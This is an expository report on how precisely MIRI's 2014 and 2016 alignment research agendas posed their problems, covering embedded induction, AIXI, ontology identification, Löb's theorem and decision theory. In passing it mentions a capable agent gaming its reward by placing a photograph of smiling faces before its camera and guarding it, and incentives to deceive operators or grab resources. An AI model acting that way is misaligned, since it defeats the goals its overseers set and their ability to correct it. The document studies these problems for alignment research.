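# How well-posed were the problems in MIRI's 2014 and 2016 technical research agendas

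## The two agendas and what makes a problem well-posed

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, doing mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its current name in 2013. MIRI published a list of open problems in 2014 and another in 2016, and invited other people to work on them. Whether others could do so depended a good deal on how MIRI had posed the problems.

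Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which came out in December of that year. MIRI later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from the second agenda, according to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The paper runs to about eleven pages before the references.

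Its starting point is expected utility, the standard account of rational choice. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. Given a choice between a sure outcome worth 5 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, such an agent takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 6. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares calls this framework the most expressive one available for describing very powerful agents, but says researchers may one day have to abandon it.

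The formula assumes that $P$, $U$ and the meaning of "if the agent takes action $a$" are already given, and most of the 2014 agenda is about how to define them. Where does $P$ come from when the agent is part of the world it is predicting? What does "if the agent takes action $a$" mean for a deterministic program that will in fact do something else? How can $U$ be defined in terms of diamonds, or people, when the agent's model of the world may be a long computation with no part labelled "diamond"? Soares and Fallenstein set out these gaps in boxes, fourteen headed "technical problem" and one headed "philosophical problem".

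| Topic | Boxed problem | The question, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What is the learning problem for an agent that its own environment computes? |
| | Ontology identification | Where in a world-model are the things a goal refers to? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | Which account of "what would happen if" always finds the best available action? |
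| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed procedure chose differently, what would follow for other algorithms? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited deduction approximate probabilities over complete theories? |
| | Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about agents smarter than itself? |
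| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust others that reason as it does, without paradox? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects that the agent may itself be dangerously flawed? |
| | Utility indifference | Can preferences switch on demand without the agent wanting to cause or prevent the switch? |
| | Domesticity | What would safely give an agent an incentive to have low impact? |
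| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can an agent build layered models in which one can locate its goals? |
| | Ambiguity identification | Which dimensions do the training data neglect? |
| | Operator modeling | How can an agent model its operator so as to extract the operator's preferences? |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What ought one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

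Each box consists of questions, usually no more than a few lines, with a pointer to a fuller discussion. The detail is in six supporting papers, one per topic, which MIRI's *Agent Foundations* page lists along with an annotated bibliography. A few boxes point to other work. The domesticity box cites a 2012 article on controlling an AI that only answers questions, and the normative uncertainty box cites William MacAskill's doctoral thesis. Read alone, the boxes make the problems look vaguer than they were.

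The second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), was meant for the case where advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends from present machine learning. MIRI announced in *New paper* that it planned to spend about half its time on this agenda. Three of the agenda's eight topics keep people involved in the system's decisions: inductive ambiguity identification (noticing when the training data do not settle a case), robust human imitation, and informed oversight (training a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess it). The other five are for systems acting on their own: generalizable environmental goals (goals about the world rather than the system's sensors), conservative concepts (ones that leave out odd and borderline examples), impact measures, mild optimization (stopping at good enough), and averting instrumental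 incentives, such as incentives to deceive operators or grab resources.

These topics are also posed as questions, but Taylor and colleagues require any solution to keep working for systems far more capable than those of 2016, so one that relies on the system not discovering some fact is unsatisfactory. They have in mind guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". This condition rules out many candidate answers but does not specify what a correct one looks like. The two lists partly overlap, since ambiguity identification is on both and impact measures are domesticity under another name.

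### Whom MIRI invited, and to do what

Soares and Fallenstein called the 2014 agenda a "call to arms". A notice of its release, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, described the readership as mainly technical, including AI scientists. Soares wrote his guide for students who hoped to become MIRI researchers and for professionals from other fields. He suggested that they attend a MIRI workshop or make progress alone. The quickest way to start alone, he said, was to read the institute's research forum, note the open problems there, "and solve one". He warned that forum posts could be quite opaque, since they were written for people who already shared the background. MIRI could not get far down the list of problems unaided, because its research team, as Soares (2015) wrote in *MIRI's Approach*, had three people.

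"Solve one" makes sense only if a newcomer can tell when a problem is solved, but the agenda did not select problems by that standard. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were uncrowded (which excluded program verification, already a busy field), useful for alignment in particular, unsafe to delegate to AI systems, and tractable. By tractable they meant "concrete and admit immediate progress". A problem can admit progress without being solvable, and they say near the end that it is unclear whether the problems "can be fully solved". The original wording was looser still. Under it, a topic was tractable if it contained some concrete open problems, even if the topic's main question was vague.

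Progress could mean finding a formal solution that assumes unlimited computing power, for a problem that nobody could previously solve even with unlimited computing power. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave this example in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015). Soares illustrates such a problem with the task of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. He argues that nobody could write even a hopelessly slow program for this task, as one could for ordinary image recognition, so solving it requires a new idea rather than more speed.

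### The chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein defend this way of working with the example of chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper showed how a machine could, in principle, choose its moves. It would list every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on until each line ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards, counting a position as won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The full tree of moves is far too large to build, so practical programs look some way ahead and estimate the rest, but the tree defines the value they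 are estimating. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, came more than forty years after the paper.

On this view, several of the 2014 problems were requests for the right formal question. The box on naturalized induction begins "What, formally, is the induction problem", and the 2014 agenda says that a formalization of corrigibility "remains elusive". Calling such problems imprecise is not yet a criticism, because MIRI had already said so. Other boxes contained much more precise problems. The one on utility indifference comes close to a yes-or-no mathematical question about whether a utility function with a certain property exists.

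I think one part of the analogy is questionable, because chess had exact rules long before Poe.

Poe could have checked whether a machine had won a game, so the problem was already clearly stated when Shannon supplied a solution in principle. Soares and Fallenstein partly concede this when they write that chess programmers needed "not only a predicate describing checkmate" but also game trees. Naturalized induction lacks a counterpart to checkmate as well as a solution in principle. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares offers closer precedents in Turing and Church, who made the informal notion of computation exact, and Kolmogorov, who did the same for probability.

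Not everyone agreed that there was an exact notion to find. In the discussion under Soares's essay, Jacob Cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations, judge them by experiment and rarely use proofs. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, until Judea Pearl and others formalized probabilistic graphical models and made a class of those rules obsolete. This precedent settles little about any particular problem on the list, because a missing formalism is easy to recognise only once someone has found it.

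### Formal statement, success criterion, fidelity

A problem has a *formal statement* if some version of it defines every object mathematically. It has a *success criterion* if someone other than the poser can tell whether a proposed solution solves it. This mattered in practice by 2016, when a funder asked twelve reviewers to assess MIRI's papers (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). A problem has *fidelity* to the extent that solving the formal version would settle the question that motivated it. In this report, a well-posed problem has all three, though a problem can have each of them in part.

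The success criterion is an old idea in AI. In 1952 John McCarthy wrote *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, partly to clarify what a "problem" is, as he recalled in a 1982 commentary. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in finitely many steps. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted the test to be mechanical. That is too strict for research problems, where a proof that competent strangers can check is enough. A list of desiderata, meaning properties one would like a solution to have, is a weaker criterion because it may be impossible to satisfy them all. Toy models, which are deliberately simplified formal settings, tend to do well on the first two tests but leave fidelity in doubt.

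Mathematicians use "well-posed" in a different sense. By Jacques Hadamard's definition, a problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem can fail this test and still be well-posed in this report's sense. For example, working out yesterday's temperatures along a metal bar from today's is a precisely stated problem, and one can check an answer by running the heat equation forwards, but tiny errors in today's readings produce enormous errors in the temperatures calculated for yesterday. An alignment problem with many different good solutions could also be well-posed in this report's sense, although it fails Hadamard's requirement of a single solution.

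### A worked example: Henkin's question

The tests can give different results, as a question from mathematical logic shows. Much of MIRI's work depends on the theorem that answers it. The question is set in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the counting numbers, their addition and their multiplication. These axioms can be used to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, or that the order of adding does not matter. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "there is a proof of $A$" becomes a statement about numbers, which logicians write as $\Box A$. For example, $\Box(2+2=4)$ means that some number codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. This statement is true, and PA can prove it.

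If PA is consistent, it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, but it also cannot prove that no such proof exists. Proving that would amount to proving PA's own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability, now called a Henkin sentence, is provable. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, find the question somewhat naive, because there are many ways to code proofs and many formulas that might "express" provability. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula. He counted a formula as expressing provability if it is provable of exactly the provable sentences, and he constructed one Henkin sentence that is provable and another that is refutable.

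Henkin suggested a simple version of the construction behind the refutable sentence. It adds the clause "and $x$ is not $t$" to a normal provability formula, where $t$ names the sentence being built. The new formula still picks out exactly the provable sentences, since the one it excludes was not provable anyway. When applied to $t$, however, the formula includes the false clause "$t$ is not $t$".

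Kreisel had a formal statement and a proof that anyone could check, but his version lacked fidelity, in the terms used here. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that such doctored formulas do not express provability, even if they are true of the same sentences.

Martin Löb's answer came in Löb's 1955 paper. He did not try to say exactly which formulas express provability. He wrote down three conditions that any reasonable candidate meets, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as follows:

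- if PA proves $A$, it proves $\Box A$;
- PA proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$;
- PA proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

From these he derived what is now Löb's theorem: if PA proves $\Box A \to A$, then PA proves $A$. PA proves that a Henkin sentence $H$ is equivalent to $\Box H$, so it proves $\Box H \to H$ and, by the theorem, $H$ itself. The answer to Henkin's question is therefore yes for every formula that meets the conditions, which is why Löb's answer settled the question and Kreisel's had not. Halbach and Visser caution that such robustness may be the exception among questions of this type.

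Löb's theorem is surprising because it means PA proves "if PA proves it, it is true" only for sentences it can prove anyway. For example, PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved this, Löb's theorem would give a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. This is Gödel's second theorem again, and Patrick LaVictoire uses the same example in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), which he wrote to explain why so many MIRI papers cite a result from 1955. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he answers that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. To act only on what it can prove and also rely on the proofs of another agent built the same way, an agent needs the principle that Löb showed it cannot have in general.

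## Learning about a world that contains the learner: problems defined by what AIXI lacks

The first group of problems in the 2014 agenda concerns agents that learn about a world and act on it. An exact theory already existed for agents outside their world, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for agents inside it.

The older theory began in 1964 with Ray Solomonoff. The supporting paper for this group, Soares (2015), *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, restates it as a scoring problem. An environment is any computer program $M$ that prints a string of 0s and 1s. On each turn a predictor $A$ sees the bits so far and gives a probability $A_t$ that the next bit, $M_t$, is 1. Its score against that program is

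$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

Only one of the two terms counts on any turn. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gives 0.9 loses 0.15 points if the bit is 1 and 3.32 points if it is 0. The overall score adds up the results against all programs, and each extra bit in a program's length $\langle M\rangle$ halves its weight:

$$SI(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}S_M(A)$$

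The ideal way to get a high score is Solomonoff induction. It starts with these weights, discards every program that has printed a wrong bit, and predicts with the remaining weights. Suppose there were only two programs, one of 10 bits that prints 0 forever and one of 15 bits that prints three 0s and then only 1s. The shorter program starts with 32 times the weight. Both remain after three 0s, so the predictor gives another 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If a 1 appears instead, only the longer program is left. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that in any computable environment the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The method is uncomputable, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever print its next bit.

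Marcus Hutter added actions in 2000. In his version the environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. If $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ collects in environment $M$, which the definition caps at 1, then the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007 is

$$LH(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}R_M(A)$$

Hutter's ideal agent for this problem is AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule for choosing an action in essentially this form:

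$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m}r_i\Big)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here $e_i$ is what the agent perceives on turn $i$, including the reward $r_i$, and $\xi$ is the combined weight of all programs that would output those percepts in response to those actions. AIXI looks ahead to turn $m$, averages over what it might perceive, and assumes it will choose well on every later turn.

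Both theories answer three questions, and naturalized induction asks the same three for an agent that its own environment computes.

| | Solomonoff | Hutter | Agent inside its world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which environments are possible? | All programs that print bits | All programs that answer actions with observations and rewards | Those that contain the agent, in a sense nobody has defined |
| How much does each count? | Half as much per extra bit of length | The same | More if simpler, by an unspecified measure |
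| What earns a high score? | Accurate prediction | Total reward | Open |

### Where the old guarantee stops

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the programs under consideration. Every program on AIXI's list is computable and AIXI is not, so a world containing AIXI is missing from the list. A computable version of AIXI has the same problem. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that take at most a million steps per turn. Because it has to run many of them, it takes more than a million steps per turn, and so does any world that computes it. Such a world is therefore not on the predictor's list, and the predictor, as Soares puts it, gives zero probability to its own existence.

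This argument removes the guarantee that the predictor will do well, but it does not prove that the predictor would do badly. A small program may print the same bits as a huge world for a long time, and a predictor that relied on the small program would be right for just as long. *Embedded World-Models*, a later MIRI introduction to these problems, objects that AIXI succeeds by assuming the world is in its hypothesis space, which an agent inside the world cannot assume. This objection is separate from the complaint that AIXI is too slow to use.

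The second fault is in the channels between agent and environment. Soares illustrates it with the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes and is meant to give each agent one. An agent can take a single prize, or it can crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. If a thermometer in the box detects that computing has made the agent too hot, the box destroys the prizes. Hutter's framework cannot express this game, because it defines an agent only as a rule that turns observations into actions. An agent that had the answer stored in memory and one that worked it out through a long calculation would be the same agent, with the same score in every environment, although only the second would overheat.

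### A precise complaint and an open request

Soares can therefore say exactly which assumptions fail, but he is much less definite about what should replace them. He wants the set of environments that embed a given algorithm, though he says that intuitions about embedding "have been difficult to formalize". The set must also contain the real world, and he does not want to assume that present-day physics is right, since physics once looked Newtonian. It is no easier to decide how to score agents, for example whether one should score higher for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. If only prediction counted, an agent could score very well by covering its camera.

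Soares and Fallenstein describe the Legg–Hutter measure as the type of formalization they are looking for, and Soares writes that an answer must yield a score comparable to $SI$. A stranger could therefore reject a proposal that produced no score or that took one of the three answers for granted. Neither paper gives a test the stranger could use to confirm that a complete proposal was the right one.

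The history of the older theory makes MIRI's 2014 request look even harder. Soares notes that Solomonoff first posed his induction problem by describing the ideal solution, and that Hutter did the same with AIXI; the neat scoring problems came afterwards. MIRI was asking for the scoring problem first, without a solution to derive it from. Soares also expected any solution to need a theory of reasoning about computations too large to carry out, which did not yet exist (logical induction came in 2016).

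### Finding diamonds in a world-model

Even a perfect theory of embedded learning would leave open what the agent is trying to achieve. AIXI maximizes a reward that arrives through its sensors. Soares points out that if the reward depends on smiling faces in a video feed, a very capable agent will probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and guard it. A score that reflects what people want has to refer to the world, not just to the agent's observations.

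His example is again the agent that should make as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" can be defined concretely by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms and adding up the count over time. The difficulty is identifying which part of the agent's world-model represents carbon atoms, and this gets harder if the agent discovers that quantum fields describe the world better than atoms do. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. In the same box, they also ask which types of world-model allow such identification at all.

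An earlier paper from the same institute had a partial method. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of an old model and which then adopts a new one. He calls this an ontological crisis. Both models have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values under that distribution. A second translation, $\psi$, goes the other way, and a computer search picks the pair that minimizes

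$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi)$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the second becomes a worse guide to the first. (The printed formula has an extra translation in both sensor terms, apparently by mistake, since the matrices would not fit together.) The first term is small if one can translate a new state into the old model, take a step there, translate back, and end up with nearly the same prediction as the new model makes. The others do the same in reverse and compare the sensor readings.

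De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| | New square 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
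|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Old square 4 was worth 1 and the others nothing, so new square 5 is now worth 1 and the others nothing. This agrees with intuition, which is the only check de Blanc has. The case is also easy because the agent's sensor reveals when it is at the right end, so matching the sensor readings is enough to pair the two end squares. The diamond problem arises because most goals do not show up so directly in the sensors.

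The difficulty returns if the agent instead wanted to stand on old square 3, which looks the same to it as old square 2. The same table now gives new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of 0.496. If the designers chose old square 3 because it was one step from the right end, new square 4 is correct. If they chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should go to new square 3. The old utility function is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the two models and the utility function can be right in both.

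De Blanc's formula measures how well each model can replace the other as a predictor, and a low value is no evidence that the translation has kept what the designers cared about. The search also doesn't reliably find the lowest value, since it got stuck at several different local optima. De Blanc, who hoped to open the question rather than settle it, calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

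### Attempts to supply the missing statement

Two years before the agenda, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had defined a score for an agent that its environment computes. The agent is a string of bits $\pi_t$ somewhere in the world, and the world's own dynamics decide what those bits become:

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

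The distribution $\rho$ describes the world, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The designers choose only the initial program, up to some maximum length, and the best program is the one with the highest $V$. One example takes place in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and $u$ is 1 while a pattern in it called its "heart" stays intact. Overheating poses no difficulty here, because the agent's computing is part of the world.

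This is a complete mathematical definition once someone supplies $\rho$ and $u$, but supplying them was the hard part. In a footnote, Soares objects that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the definition sheds little light on naturalized induction. That is slightly harsh, since Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution like Solomonoff's, biased by whatever people know. But they admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. They also observe that if an environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives it zero reward and gives every other agent the maximum. No agent does well in every environment, so how agents rank depends on how much weight $\rho$ gives each environment.

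MIRI's own researchers made more progress on the narrower question of whether an agent's list of possible worlds can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. The obstacle is self-reference, because a program that could predict its own output could then do the opposite. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. When the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. This prevents a contradiction when a program asks about itself and does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

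Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used these oracles to settle an old question in game theory. Players who learn about each other by updating on evidence need a "grain of truth", meaning that each assigns nonzero probability to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who reason about the whole class. They proved that the ideal agent for the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle is itself computable with the same oracle, so the class includes environments that contain other such agents.

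Wyeth and Hutter think this version of AIXI may be underappreciated, partly because some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can make guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually stop changing, although one may never know when they have. They also consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation. The agent still has separate channels for actions and percepts, so the amount of computing it does can affect the world only through its actions, and the model still cannot represent the Heating Up game.

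The same paper tests a simpler repair, in which the agent applies Solomonoff's distribution to its actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in about the easiest environment possible, where each percept copies the last action, there is a sequence of actions for which the agent never reliably learns this rule. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes the problem in deterministic environments. But the bad sequence is one that an adversary would pick, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce it. The failure that had motivated reflective AIXI was therefore still partly a conjecture ten years later.

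In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a mostly Google group that includes Hutter, went further by giving agents beliefs about "universes". Each universe combines the agent's policy with its environment, so the agent has to learn about itself as well as its surroundings. Simpler universes get more weight, and a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, so the agent treats its own behavior as evidence about others like it.

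This is close to the wording of the 2014 box, with a class of worlds that contain the agent, a simplicity prior over them and a score. But the score is still reward, and each universe here produces actions and percepts already labelled as such, so the agent does not have to be found among atoms or cells. Meulemans and colleagues therefore don't have to define what it means for a physical world to embed an algorithm, which was the first thing Soares could not define.

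Kosoy and Appel (2021) address that definition in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Their hypotheses are joint beliefs about physical states and the outputs of programs. Each belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so an agent can leave parts of a world larger than itself undescribed. They calculate from such a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different.

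Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.7, so by one of Kosoy and Appel's theorems the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the lower bound would be zero. On this account, an agent exists wherever the universe runs its source code, and it can locate itself by determining on which inputs the universe runs that code.

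The agent's score is

$$g(G)=-\log\Pr_{\pi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G)\big]$$

where $L$ is expected loss and $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as agent $G$, the score is 10 in base 2. This gives answers to two of the three questions. The remaining one is how to weight the hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel list a natural counterpart of Solomonoff's prior among their open problems.

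Their theory also addresses diamonds, by assigning value to the running of certain computations. One picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" is well defined, then asks whether the universe runs the computation that simulates a history containing diamonds. Kosoy acknowledges that this solves ontology identification by asserting what the correct ontology is. People who want physical diamonds may not accept it, since an accurate computer simulation of a diamond-filled world would seem to count too. The original theory also required that running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel considered this odd, because people can easily imagine worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) replaces the definitions that led to this result.

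These proposals answer different questions. Orseau and Ring say how to rank programs once a description of the world is available. The work on reflective oracles shows how an agent's hypotheses can include its equals and itself. Kosoy and Appel say what it means for a world to run an agent. A researcher could accept all three, and the 2014 box gives no reason to treat any one as the solution.

### How the two problems do on the three tests

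Naturalized induction had no formal statement in 2014, because the problem was to find one. It had about half of a success criterion. A proposal would visibly fail if it left one of the three questions unanswered, but if it answered all three, someone would still have had to judge whether the answers were good. Only the proposals can be assessed for fidelity to the original question, and they vary a good deal. The grain-of-truth theorem is the cleanest result but settles the least of that question, since it keeps AIXI's input and output channels between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesian physicalism settles more, but only for readers who accept its view of what exists.

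Ontology identification does somewhat better on the first test and worse on the third. De Blanc stated the problem formally for finite models, and anyone can check whether one translation scores better than another. This is not enough, because two designers with the same utility function can need different translations, as in the altered corridor. The diamond example can expose a bad method, such as one that fills the world with pictures of diamonds. It can't be used to confirm that a method is good, because defining diamond in terms of carbon atoms leaves open what should count as diamond in a world whose physics has no atoms.

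## Decision theory without an agreed test of success

An agent with a sound model of the world and a clear goal still has to choose an action by comparing the consequences of those available. But a deterministic program will take only one of these actions, so the consequences of the others never happen. The decision theory part of the 2014 agenda is about those hypothetical consequences.

In the box on the theory of counterfactuals, Soares and Fallenstein ask for a theory that yields a procedure "which always identifies the best action available to a given agent". In the box on logical counterfactuals, they ask what it would imply for other algorithms if a deterministic procedure selected a different action from the one it really selects, and whether anyone can formalize such suppositions "in a satisfactory way". Neither box defines "best" or "satisfactory". Their supporting paper, *Toward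 Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), says that "a well-posed question often frames its answer", and most of the paper tries to find that question.

### How "best" presupposes the answer

Suppose a program can press a left or a right button. It presses left and earns 10. Left was the best action if pressing right would have earned less, but nobody can observe what right would have earned, because the program never pressed it. To judge the action, one has to construct a hypothetical world in which the program pressed right, and a theory of counterfactuals is a set of rules for constructing such worlds.

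One theory might construct a world in which the program goes right and earns 7, which makes left the best action, while another might construct a world in which it goes right and earns 12, which makes right the best. A procedure that maximizes utility by either theory's rules always finds the best action as that theory defines it, so both procedures satisfy the 2014 box. Choosing between them requires a standard that comes from neither theory, and the box doesn't provide one.

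An obvious remedy is to run different programs on the same problem and compare what each one actually earns. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, remark that correct counterfactuals seem easy to write down from outside a problem. Whoever sets the problem can swap one agent for another, which an agent inside it can't do. Even someone outside the problem has to decide what else changes when the program is swapped.

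### An exact copy and a predictor

Two identical deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard academic theory, holds fixed everything that an action does not physically affect, including the copy's move. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p+(1-p)=2p+1$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence about the rest of the world. The copy makes the same move as the program, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

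Programs that defect against their copies get 1, and programs that cooperate get 2. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that cooperating is right. But they accept CDT's verdict that a programmer who can rewrite one of the programs after the copying should make it defect. If the programmer rewrites the program before it is copied, the program should cooperate. The two sides agree about every payoff but disagree about which ones to compare, because a defender of CDT thinks that making a choice is like rewriting one program, while Soares and Fallenstein think it is like rewriting both.

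The 2014 agenda also raises the case of an opponent whose move matches the agent's only 98% of the time. If the moves match with probability $m$, the expected payoff under EDT is $2m$ for cooperating and $3-2m$ for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better under EDT once $m$ exceeds 75%, whereas a causal theorist still defects at 98%.

Newcomb's problem is a similar puzzle. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) traces it to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick, who found two seemingly valid arguments with opposite conclusions. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

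Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *q*. Given that the agent takes one box, its expected winnings in dollars are 1,000,000*q*. Given that it takes both, they are 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Taking one box has the higher expected winnings when *q* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. A causal theorist instead starts from the probability *f* that the million is already in the box, which the agent's choice cannot change.

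| Method of scoring | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Causal, for any probability *f* that the box is full | 1,000,000*f* | 1,000,000*f* + 1,000 |

Each theory does best by its own measure of success. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem richer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) attributes the standard reply to James Joyce, who holds that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, a one-boxer who finds the million has still given up $1,000, and a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have done better. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) points out that the problem requires nothing fantastic if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to favor one box, but it still argues for taking both.

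### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It differs from CDT in two ways. First, before it observes anything, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. It judges policies by their expected utility at that point, and follows the chosen policy once it has made its observation. Second, when the agent evaluates a policy, it imagines its algorithm giving a different output everywhere the algorithm runs, including in a copy or in a predictor's simulation.

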